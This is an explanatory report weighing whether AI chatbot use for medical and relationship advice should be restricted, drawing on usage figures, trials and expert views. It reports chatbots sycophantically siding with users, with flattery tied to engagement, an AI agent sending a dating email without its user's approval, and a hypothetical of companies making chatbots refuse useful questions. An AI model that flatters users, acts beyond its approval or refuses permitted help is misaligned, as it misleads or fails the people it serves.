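# Should people restrict their use of AI for medical decisions and relationship advice?

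## What people ask chatbots, and what restricting that could mean

General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are conversational AI systems that answer questions on any subject and that no regulator has approved as medical devices. People use them to write emails and code, and also to ask what to do about a rash, a prescription, a silent boyfriend or a quarrel with a sister. Some people want a qualified professional to take responsibility for advice on such personal questions, some would let adults ask what they like, and some want limits that depend on what the person is deciding. "Restriction" here means any limit on the use of AI advice, from a person's own habit of not asking to an act of parliament.

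### How common the use is

The largest published figures for health come from OpenAI. According to its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million or more regular users sends such a message each week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. Some accounts, including Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, give the 40 million as a number of questions. OpenAI refers to users, and its other numbers fit only that reading, because 40 million questions a day would be 280 million a week, while the company puts the weekly total of health messages in the billions.

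The weekly audience seems to be growing. OpenAI put it at more than 230 million people in January, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health Can Be Linked With Medical Records, Wellness Apps* (2026). By the July launch of a new health feature, the company claimed more than 300 million, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT can now connect to your Apple Health data*.

"Healthcare" is a wide category, though, covering insurance claims, lab reports and preparation for appointments as well as symptoms. OpenAI also stresses that seven in ten American health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is less striking than it sounds, because those hours make up only 37.5% of a day. If questions were spread evenly round the clock, over 60% would fall outside them, although people sleep for some of that time. OpenAI published these numbers in a document that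 also asks the American medical regulator for a clearer route to market for consumer AI medical devices, so it had a reason to present the use as large and helpful.

There is less data on relationship advice. On 29 November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had given it. OpenAI has not published the document. Users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to Guyot's (2026) *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, which cites the Times report. Nearly half of those conversations concern conflicts with other people, according to Infobae, which works out to roughly 7% of all conversations. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida* notes that the figures don't show how many different people ask, how often they come back, or how many act on what they read.

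Anthropic's count is lower and better documented. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, about 639,000 in all, and used an automatic classifier to find that users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of them. Health and wellness made up 27% of that group and relationships 12%, so relationship guidance comes to about 0.7% of all the conversations, a tenth of the share that the leaked ChatGPT figures imply.

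Much of that difference probably comes from how conversations were counted. Anthropic included only those in which people asked what they themselves should do, and left out requests for objective information or general opinions. Claude's users also differ, with programming making up a much larger share of their use.

OpenAI's own figures differ. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The sample ended in mid-2025, so some of the rise to 7% may be real. But the study counted single messages, while the leaked document counts conversations. The study's classifier also put each message into exactly one of 24 categories, so it could easily have put a request to soften a text to a husband under "personal writing or communication".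 The safest estimate is that relationship advice accounts for between 1% and 7% of uses, and even 1% means a great many people.

### How a chatbot produces advice

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

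Developers build the model in two stages, which Chatterji and colleagues outline. In pre-training, they adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. At this point the model can only continue a passage, so it might follow a question about chest pain with another question about chest pain. In post-training, the developers push it towards replies that count as good. They can show it sample questions with ideal answers, reward replies that match a known true answer, or reward replies that score well with a second model trained to grade quality. If the second model imitates people's ratings, the method is a form of preference training.

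That last method works only for questions that have a true answer, such as whether two medicines interact. The question of whether to forgive an affair has no true answer, so training for questions like that has to rely on somebody's idea of a good reply.

Neither stage guarantees that a given reply is right. Small (2026) writes in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a 'Dedicated Space' for Medical Questions* that chatbots predict likely responses, "not necessarily correct ones". The likely reply to a common complaint will often be correct, but a wrong reply can be just as fluent as a right one.

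The other limit is the information a chatbot receives. A doctor can press on an abdomen, notice a limp, or ask about something the patient did not think to mention. A chatbot can also ask questions, but it cannot examine anyone, and its reply depends on the words and files the user supplies. Science News reports on an Oxford experiment in which two volunteers described the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The case was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and can kill. Both volunteers mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised seeking immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and may well treat both messages alike, but they would still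 depend on what the user tells them.

Companies are giving chatbots more medical information about their users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026) announced that eligible American users could connect their medical records and data from Apple's health app. This partly answers the objection that the model lacks the patient's history. But connecting records doesn't replace an examination, and Digital Trends noted OpenAI's warning that the connected information may be incomplete or out of date.

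No comparable record exists for a quarrel. A user can paste in months of text messages, but the user chooses which months, and the other person gets no chance to explain what they meant. A friend who hears one side has the same limitation as a chatbot, but has often met the other person. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have found their models drawing firm conclusions from such one-sided accounts.

### Information, recommendation, decision

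People who argue about "AI advice" often mean different things by it. Someone who asks about the usual side effects of an antidepressant, or what happens in couples counselling, wants information. Chatterji and colleagues define this as facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. A training plan fitted to one runner's goals and fitness falls outside this definition because it depends on who is asking.

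"Should I stop taking the antidepressant?" and "Should I break up with him?" are requests for a recommendation. Anthropic arrived at its 6% by counting similar questions, such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?"

Information can act as a recommendation, which is a particular problem in medicine. "Is a stiff neck with a headache serious?" is a request for information, but the reply "usually not" will keep some people at home. Anyone writing a rule that permits information and bars recommendations has to decide how to treat that question. Some requests also fit neither group well. Couples who turn to a chatbot in the middle of an argument may not be deciding anything. Dir.bg's *Все повече хора поверяват любовния си живот на изкуствения интелект* reports that they do it to calm down and look at the conflict from another angle.

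A person hands over the decision when they do what the reply recommends without weighing it, or let software act in their place. The wording of a question seldom shows whether this is happening. Someone who asks whether to stop a medicine may be collecting opinions, or may intend to stop that night if the answer is yes. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as family, a professional or a website, and the rest may have had one without mentioning it. The researchers say they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

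Some people let AI carry out parts of their dating life for them. Infobae reports that Kyle, a New York finance worker in his late twenties, gave an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) access to his email, calendar and credit card so that it could arrange dates. ChatGPT drafted his messages to women, and once an email went out without his approval.

Cases like his are probably a small part of the whole. Anthropic researchers searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot was weakening people's own judgement. Главком's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів* reports that they found potentially dangerous cases in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the type of risk. This count comes from transcripts, so it too leaves out what people did after the conversation.

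### Four kinds of restriction

The mildest restriction is a personal rule, such as never changing a dose on a chatbot's advice alone, or never asking one about a partner while still angry. It applies only to the person who makes it and takes almost no effort to adopt. It is also easiest to break in the situations it was meant for, for example when someone has a frightening symptom at two in the morning.

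A product rule is a limit that a company sets on its own service, and some change much more than others. Under OpenAI's terms, its health service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, as Small points out. That term does not by itself stop the model from naming a probable cause, and OpenAI's own publicity includes a case in which ChatGPT did so. A rule about the content of replies goes further. PC Gamer's *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer' when asked* covers one, under which ChatGPT is not supposed to tell a user whether to break up with a boyfriend. Users who dislike a product rule can ask another company's chatbot.

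Required professional approval means that a qualified person must review the advice or take responsibility for it, before or after it reaches the user. This makes an identifiable, licensed professional accountable, but it also brings back the cost and waiting that some users were trying to avoid. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

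Legal restrictions differ from other kinds of restriction mainly in who enforces them. A law can ban a use, require professional approval, or set a product rule for every company, and users cannot escape it by switching apps. Governments have begun to legislate in this area. Australia, for example, has a proposed ban on emotional intimacy between chatbots and minors.

Someone can support one of these kinds of restriction without supporting the others. Suppose a woman on blood-pressure tablets feels dizzy whenever she stands up, and at nine in the evening she asks a chatbot whether to skip tomorrow's dose. She might make it a firm rule to change nothing until she has spoken to a pharmacist. She might also want the company to make the chatbot ask about fainting and chest pain before it answers. She could still oppose a law against chatbots discussing doses, because the reply may persuade her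 to ring an out-of-hours line that night.

A man whose girlfriend has not answered his messages for two days might ask a chatbot whether to end things. He may welcome a product rule that makes the chatbot withhold a verdict and help him think the matter through. He would probably find it absurd to require a licensed therapist's approval, since people he knows need no licence to tell him to leave her. Yet he might want a licensed professional to approve advice about the woman's tablets. His view of restriction depends on the decision at stake and on who would otherwise give the advice.

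### Why medicine and relationships differ

Medical advice from a chatbot can sometimes be checked with a measurement. OpenAI tells the story of Ayrin Santoso, who was in San Francisco when her mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family put it down to tiredness. Santoso typed the symptoms into OpenAI's chatbot, which warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. Her mother then measured her blood pressure. A normal reading would have counted against a hypertensive crisis, but hers supported the warning, and she went to hospital. OpenAI chose this case to advertise its product, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

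Infobae gives the question of whether a partner will come to love the user again as an example of one nobody can answer. Waiting does not settle most relationship questions. If a wife leaves and is happier a year later, no one knows how the marriage would have gone if she had stayed. Medicine has the same problem with a single patient, because nobody sees what would have happened without the drug. It gets around this by comparing groups of patients in trials and writing the results into guidelines. This works because nearly everyone agrees that fewer strokes are better, but there is no such agreement about whether fewer divorces would be better.

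More than 260 doctors from 60 countries graded over 600,000 ChatGPT health replies for OpenAI over two years, according to the Russian-language report *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026). The report notes that a doctor's opinion of a reply is not clinical validation, and that OpenAI has published nothing on what happened to patients who used the service. Those outcomes are the most important measure of medical advice.

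In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a different sort of test for personal and emotional questions, MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Ámbito, the test measures whether the chatbot asks for enough information, respects the user's own choice and recognises when someone needs professional help. These are standards for the chatbot's conduct, so the test would not detect a reply that met them all but left the user worse off.

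Medical and relationship advice also differ in whom a mistake harms. A person who acts on bad medical advice mostly harms themselves, which matters to anyone who thinks adults may take their own risks. Advice about a marriage affects a second person, who did not ask for it and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

These differences between medical and relationship questions have exceptions. Parents and carers ask medical questions about other people. Some medical decisions, such as whether to accept a risky operation for the chance of a few more months of life, depend on what the patient values, which no guideline can supply. Some relationship questions also have answers that most counsellors would accept. For example, someone whose partner has threatened to kill them needs a way to safety, whatever the partner's version of events.

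## The case for requiring a responsible professional

The volunteer in the Oxford experiment whom GPT-4o told to rest in a dark room was working from a script and came to no harm. A real patient who took that advice could have died, and the case for requiring a professional begins with such patients. No single author makes the whole argument. Doctors, researchers and officials have each supplied parts of it, and put together they run like this:

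1. Some wrong advice causes harm that nobody can undo. Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the Oxford trial, warned of chatbots "failing to recognise when urgent help is needed" in the university's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026).
2. Users often cannot tell good advice from bad. Chatbots in the trial gave a mixture of both, which participants "struggled to distinguish".
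3. Someone other than the user therefore has to catch the mistakes, and needs a strong reason to do it.
4. A chatbot company's reason is too weak. Chatbots "do not carry responsibility for medical decisions", as a gynaecologist, Dr Murage, writes in The Standard's *Health chatbots can help but they shouldn't replace your doctor*. Companies may also profit from pleasing replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, concluded that the flattery which harms users "also drives engagement".
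5. A clinician's reason is strong. Clinicians owe each patient a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care. If they fail in it, the patient can sue and a regulator can strike them off the professional register.
6. In a quarrel, the advice also affects someone who is absent from the conversation. The chatbot "only has access to one narrated perspective", as Khawaja (2026), in *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice*, puts it.

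On this view, people should get a chatbot's advice on serious medical and relationship decisions only if a qualified professional has reviewed it or takes responsibility for it.

That last step follows only if alternatives such as better testing or a law that makes companies pay for harm would not protect users well enough. Most of the people quoted above do not claim this.

### What the holders ask for

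Adam Mahdi, senior author on the Oxford trial, wants developers to test these systems with "diverse, real users", as is required for new medicines. Payne, a GP (family doctor), goes further in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, writing that chatbots should not act as "the front door to healthcare". She compares them to secretaries, who can draft clinical notes, summarise records and write referral letters. She wants policymakers to see evidence from real use before they bring chatbots into frontline care. But she still sees a place for AI in medicine, and she does not propose to stop people asking chatbots about their health.

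Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional". He was commenting on other researchers' test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. Those researchers advise anyone with chest pain or shortness of breath to seek care directly, but also say people need not give up AI health tools.

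On relationships, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and their co-authors want rules that treat sycophancy as a harm in its own right. Regulators could require developers to measure, before releasing a model, how often it sides with users. Sycophancy "needs regulation and oversight", Jurafsky says in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Cheng's advice to users is stricter. She tells them not to use AI "as a substitute for people" in relationship matters, but those people could be friends or sisters rather than professionals.

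Doctors' organisations come closer to the full conclusion. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that call physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care. The policies also call for regulations that would make any use of AI in health care physician-led, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Despite this broad wording, the policies address tools that support clinicians' decisions and insurers' decisions about coverage, so they probably don't apply to a woman at home asking ChatGPT about her blood-pressure tablets. The AMA (2026) had asked Congress in April for stronger safeguards for mental-health chatbots.

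Others have warned the public without proposing a requirement. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of chatbots first in its yearly list of health technology hazards (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). It recommends that users check answers with a knowledgeable source and that health systems train clinicians and audit their tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*. Ed Middleton of the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, accepts chatbots for general information but says they should not replace a professional's advice, in Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media*. In Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, the bioethicist David Shaw recommends reliable sources such as Britain's National Health Service,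 advice that people could follow by reading its website without consulting a professional.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The Mount Sinai researchers describe an asthma case in which ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that chatbots often make this mistake, naming the right condition without conveying how urgent it is.

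A needless trip to hospital usually takes up an evening and perhaps brings a large bill. If a missed emergency is a thousand times as bad as that, going is the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above roughly one in a thousand. A chatbot that replies "probably a migraine" could be right 99 times in 100 and still give bad advice, because the remaining 1% chance of an emergency is ten times that threshold.

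This is a good argument for cautious replies but a weaker one for professional approval, since a chatbot could tell everyone with a sudden, severe headache to go to hospital without a doctor reading the conversation. Approval also takes time, and in an emergency the delay can cause irreversible harm. If Ayrin Santoso had waited for a reviewer before she saw the warning about her mother's blood pressure, her mother would have reached hospital later. A workable requirement would have to let urgent warnings through at once and hold reassurance for review, so the software would have to tell the two apart.

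Doctors, like AI, miss emergencies, sometimes over the phone late at night. Whether consulting a professional makes an irreversible mistake less likely depends on how often doctors and AI each make such mistakes, and on whether the person would have reached a professional at all.

### Advice whose quality the user cannot see

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, says in Pulse's *GPs forced to ‘undo’ incorrect AI information patients read* that chatbots are often "both confident and wrong". Advisers in medicine and government, by contrast, are expected to say how sure they are. He is especially concerned about people who have several conditions at once, a rare disease, or an ethnic background with a different pattern of disease. GPs then spend part of a short appointment correcting what the patient has read. Whitty's warning is about current products, and he expects the models to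 "get a lot better".

Users would struggle to judge chatbots' advice even if chatbots expressed doubt well. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) draws on research that treats algorithmic advice as a "credence good", something whose quality the buyer cannot observe directly. People judge it by signs such as fluent language and a confident tone. A doctor's advice is also a credence good. Most patients cannot tell whether a prescription is right, which is a large part of why states license doctors.

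The state checks advisers through licensing, but it also checks medicines themselves, which patients are no better able to judge. Premise 2 supports either kind of check. People who hold this view and ask for trials and audits are in effect proposing to treat chatbots like medicines, while the full argument implies treating chatbots' advice like a doctor's.

### The comparison with drug trials

A drug company first tests a new drug in the laboratory. It then gives the drug to a randomly chosen group of patients and compares them with a group that received a placebo or the existing treatment. A regulator allows the sale only if the benefits outweigh the harms. Mahdi's comparison is strongest on the step from laboratory to patient. The chatbots in the Oxford trial did well when researchers gave them the cases directly, but the people who used them decided no better than a control group. An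 exam score, like a promising laboratory result, does not show how well a chatbot will help someone who is frightened and in pain.

The comparison with drugs is weaker in another respect, because a drug's formula stays fixed while companies change their models every few months. The trial tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all old by now. Payne replies that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Even if they do, each new version would need its own evidence, and Kohane's routine evaluation suits a changing product better than a single approval before launch.

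Regulators also approve a drug for specific conditions, while people can ask a general-purpose chatbot about anything. The Oxford trial used ten scenarios, and a chatbot could pass all ten and still give dangerous advice about taking a medicine during pregnancy. The participants were not ill, so the trial measured their decisions rather than their health. A full equivalent of a drug trial would follow real patients for months.

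Pharmacies sell some medicines without a prescription because regulators have judged that people can use them safely on their own. By the same reasoning, if well-run trials show that a chatbot helps people recognise emergencies, it should be available without a doctor's approval, at least for that purpose. The comparison therefore supports requiring a professional until such evidence exists, and making the requirement permanent only for uses as risky as those of prescription drugs.

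### Someone to answer for the advice

A doctor who sends a patient home knows that she may have to defend the decision. This gives her a reason to ask one more question, or to admit that she isn't sure. If she is careless, the patient can claim compensation and the regulator can stop her treating anyone else.

Bertina and Shakeri, who work at an AI company, argue that nobody behind a chatbot is in this position. They use the philosophical term "responsibility gap" for cases where a system that learns causes harm and so many parties share the blame that no one is held responsible. Designers, the company that runs the service, regulators and the user all contribute to the result. A tribunal can also ask a doctor for her reasons and check them against the notes, but no one can explain precisely why a model produced one sentence and not another.

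Part of the responsibility gap comes from AI itself, at least in its present form. A model has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, and greater accuracy would not change that. But the company that runs it does have money. The law determines how far the company is liable for bad advice, and some lawyers and legislators want to extend malpractice liability to cover that advice. A company that expected to pay for missed emergencies would have a reason to prevent them, as a hospital does. Part of the gap is therefore legal, and legislators could narrow it without putting a doctor into every conversation.

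The worry about profit also applies to how companies run these products. Participants in the Stanford experiments rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. A company that measures success by user satisfaction will tend to produce more such replies, and if it sells advertising, each return visit earns it money. Professionals have financial interests too, since a therapist paid by the session earns more from a client who never feels ready to stop. But a therapist who exploits this breaks a professional code and risks her licence, while Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a "currently unregulated category of harm".

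If a professional signs off on an AI's advice, the patient can sue the professional over it. Signing off improves the advice only if the professional reads it closely enough to find any mistakes.

### The person who is not in the conversation

Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist quoted by FlowingData (2025), says a good therapist makes people "recognize their blind spots" and see the other person's side. Khawaja points out that trained professionals probe and notice gaps. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often than replies that disagreed with the user.

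Developers could correct that omission, but the model would still have to infer the husband's side without hearing from him. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on couples in conflict, cites a series of 25 experiments in which people understood someone else better after getting that person's view directly, while being told to imagine it did not help.

A licensed therapist who sees only the wife has the same limit. The therapist may ask better questions but cannot supply the husband's account. The remedy is to include him, as couples therapists do. A couple could also use a chatbot together, but including both people doesn't guarantee a fair answer. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a reporter recorded a conversation with her boyfriend and gave ChatGPT the transcript. Its answer was that she was carrying the emotional labour, and this didn't change when she asked for more balance.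 She got an answer she thought accurate only after she asked what was missing on her own side. This is one couple's experience, but the first answer favoured the person typing even though the transcript included her boyfriend's words.

### Advice that friends give without a licence

Friends often tell each other to leave their partners after hearing only one side, and they have no duty of care. Newspaper columnists do the same for strangers and are paid for it. Bertina and Shakeri cite an experiment in which participants rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from advice columns as more balanced and more helpful than the columnists' answers. These ratings are weak evidence of good advice, given how much people like agreement. Even so, anyone who would require a therapist's approval for the chatbot but not for the columnist has to explain why they should be treated differently.

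Friends have a stake in how their advice turns out, since they may have to sit beside the husband at dinner next month. An interviewee in the Australian lifestyle magazine WHO complains that AI has no such stake, calling it a presence in the relationship that "isn't accountable for outcomes". Advice columnists aren't very accountable either, so this lack of accountability cannot justify requiring a licence for AI but not for them.

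In the Stanford tests, chatbots also sided with the user 49% more often than people did, on average. But the researchers report that they can modify models to reduce this, and that even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

The most important difference between a friend and an AI model is scale. A fault in one model can affect millions of quarrels in the same week, far more than a friend with bad judgement could. But the developer can find and fix such a fault centrally, which would be faster than hiring therapists to approve replies one at a time. For ordinary relationship advice, scale is therefore a much better argument for the audits that Cheng and Jurafsky propose than for requiring a professional.

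The case for requiring a responsible professional is stronger when someone's life may be in danger, for example when a partner is violent or a user is suicidal after a breakup. The Mount Sinai researchers found that ChatGPT Health showed alerts for a suicide crisis line more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they intended to harm themselves. A friend might miss the danger too, but few people would consider a friend's help enough in that situation.

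## The case for leaving people free to use AI advice

A rule that requires people to consult a professional protects only those who can get one. In Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that chatbots bring "a risk of bad things happening". But he calls the status quo dangerous too, and asks of anyone who consults a chatbot, "without it, what would you have done?"

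Several other doctors and scholars make the same comparison. Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID response, tells Axios it is "absurd" to demand that chatbots be as good as a physician when they are so much more convenient. Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, argues in *AI Could Have Helped My Sister* that any serious evaluation must compare AI with "what we've currently got". Adam Rodman, a Boston physician, thinks chatbots are a net good if people use them appropriately, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026).

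They defend the user's freedom to ask, but most would still put demands on the companies. Wachter says "there should be standards" in Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), and Jha doesn't consider chatbots "ready for prime time" at diagnosis. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has promoted medical AI for years, writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026) that he hopes it will give patients more autonomy. He also says consumer health chatbots need "much tighter testing", according to Health Populi's *Healthcare AI direct to consumer everything everywhere all at once* (2026).

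### When no professional is available

KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. About a third had used AI for health information in the past year. Of those users, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, these figures were 29% and 38%.

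West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a larger survey, found that 14% of recent users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit. The share was 32% among those earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% among those earning $180,000 or more.

Hiring enough doctors to close this gap would be hard. Wachter cites an estimate that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day to deliver all the recommended preventive care, not counting time spent treating sick patients. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter bets on a giant leap for AI in health care* (2026), he says he doubts that anyone can fix primary care if the law requires human oversight for everything.

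OpenAI, which profits from this use, makes the access argument with its own data. It counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. But its state-by-state figures, which it says cover a month, total only about 555,000. One of the two periods is probably wrong, and the true weekly number could be about a quarter of the reported figure.

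Anthropic reports that some people told Claude they could not reach or afford a professional, but it does not say what share did. It mentions them when discussing high-stakes questions, mostly about law, parenting, health and money. Neither that finding nor the two health surveys measures how many people ask a chatbot about their marriage because they cannot get couples counselling.

The price gap can still be large. Wachter compares a psychiatrist at $300 an hour with a chatbot at $20 a month, and asks whether the chatbot is good enough. At those prices, twelve weekly sessions would cost $3,600 and three months of the chatbot $60. Couples counselling also needs a partner who agrees to come, so a woman whose husband refuses can only see a therapist alone, if she can pay.

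Most people who ask chatbots about health do have a doctor, however. In the West Health survey, 84% of recent users had still seen a provider, while 14% had skipped a visit because of the AI's answers. Some of them no doubt avoided an unnecessary visit, but others may have missed treatment they needed, and a survey can't show how many were in each group. In HPPR's *AI chatbots could make healthcare more accessible* (2026), Philip Bernard, a Dallas physician who thinks it unrealistic to tell patients not to use AI, advises them to use it under the care of a doctor they trust. This is sensible advice for the 84%, but it doesn't help people who have no doctor.

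Access to advice is worth having only if people decide better with it. The Oxford trial tested Wachter's question by comparing people who used chatbots with a control group who used whatever sources they would normally use at home. The chatbot users decided no better. For most people without a doctor, the alternative is a web search, so a chatbot has to be better than that, and Jha believes it already is. Even a correct answer may not be enough. In a message to HIFA, an online health forum, Blease asks what use an accurate diagnosis is to patients who lack electricity or the medicines to treat them.

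### Doctors and friends also get things wrong

Doctors make serious mistakes. Topol cites a Johns Hopkins estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. Doctors also treat people unequally. Wachter describes an Atlanta study in which white patients got more pain medicine than Black patients with the same fracture. He warns that a model could learn this pattern and spread it, though he thinks software is more likely than people to find and reduce such bias.

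A high rate of medical error shows why a patient might want a second opinion, which many people get from a chatbot, though it doesn't show that a chatbot would have caught the errors. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor. OpenAI describes the case of Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer refused to pay for a therapy his clinician had recommended. He used ChatGPT to assemble a review of the research and won his appeal. A rule against using chatbots for serious illness would have denied him that help, although this is another case that OpenAI chose.

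Friends take sides in a quarrel too, but that is a poor argument for asking a chatbot, at least until developers correct chatbots' bias towards the user. In the Stanford tests, chatbots took the user's side more often than people did. A friend's or relative's bias can also be easier to allow for. If a woman's brother has never liked her husband, she knows it and can take it into account when he tells her to leave. A chatbot has no such history with the couple, so it can look neutral when it isn't.

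### A claim to information about one's own life

Adults are free to refuse a treatment, read a pharmacology textbook, or leave a marriage that others admire. It would be strange to trust them with these decisions and then stop them from asking AI for help. David Blumenthal, a former president of the Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy foundation, told Axios, "We don't regulate the availability of information in the United States." He thinks rating agencies may emerge to tell people which chatbots are reliable for what, while leaving the choice to the user.

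The case for free use is strongest when the information is already the patient's own. In KFF's poll, 28% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. If the law barred chatbots from explaining results, these people would have days to worry about an unexplained number. A patient quoted by Scientific American says that Claude's explanations let her "engage more fully in shared decision-making" with her doctors.

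OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026) asks policymakers to strengthen patients' right to obtain their records and pass them to AI tools. OpenAI would benefit, because its health service can do more with more records. But the document also supports a ban on AI systems that pose as licensed clinicians. OpenAI therefore accepts that rules can limit what companies present to people without taking away people's right to ask AI for advice.

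The main weakness of the autonomy argument is that people's claim to information is a reason not to withhold it from them, but it doesn't settle what a company may sell as guidance. Anyone is free to read about a drug, but its manufacturer still needs approval to sell it as a treatment. A law could similarly leave every medical fact open to chatbot users and make companies liable when their chatbots advise someone having a heart attack to rest. Users would still be free to ask, although companies that feared lawsuits might make their chatbots refuse useful questions.

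Decisions about a marriage also affect the other spouse, and a wife's right to run her own life doesn't extend to running her husband's. Still, few people think she needs his consent to talk to her sister about him, and it's hard to see why she should need it to talk to a chatbot.

### Questions people would not ask a person

In KFF's poll, 36% of AI health users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. In West Health's survey, 18% had been too embarrassed to talk to a person and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider. A man who notices a sore after an affair may put off both his medical and marital questions for weeks if he can only ask another person.

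Privacy is a much better argument against requiring professional approval than against requiring companies to test their models before release, because only professional approval would bring back the human reader he was trying to avoid.

Someone who tells an AI a secret he keeps from people he knows is still sharing it with a company. OpenAI promises not to train its base models on health records that users connect, or use them to target ads, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026). But it may use conversations that mention those records to improve its models, unless the user turns off a setting. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026), Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns that sharing medical records with AI can expose people to new risks. KFF found that 77% of Americans were concerned about the privacy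 of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded some of their own. Someone who pastes in a partner's messages gives up the partner's privacy too.

Secrecy also hides mistakes. Doctors and regulators usually cannot see the conversation behind a bad decision, according to researchers writing in *Nature Health* (reported in Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem*). The researchers want companies to build systems that flag harmful advice and to give users their chat histories. Patients who were willing could then show a doctor what they had read. In a survey cited by TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026), 39% of patients feared that their doctor would judge them for using AI. Stern official warnings could add to that fear and lead more patients to hide what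 a chatbot told them.

### Evidence about models that companies have replaced

The Oxford trial appeared in February 2026, 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of the models it tested. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) reported the result in the present tense. Researchers need time to recruit participants, analyse the results and get a paper through review, and companies release several models in the meantime. A legislator who waits for published trials may regulate products that few people still use.

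AI companies say their newer models are much better. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, told Axios that the latest GPT-5 models correctly refer nearly 99% of emergencies. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

Both figures come from the companies' own tests. Singhal's figure also leaves out how often the models tell healthy people to go to hospital, so a chatbot that told everyone to go would score 100%. The delay can also be short. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and by early March the Mount Sinai researchers had published a test in which it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in about half of emergencies.

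Better models may not fix a problem that starts with the user. Wachter notes that a patient may have a hundred facts to offer and no reason to know which one matters. Doctors deal with this by asking about fever, a stiff neck or sensitivity to light before they name a cause. Wachter expects patient chatbots to learn to ask such questions, and AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) makes that a condition of safe use.

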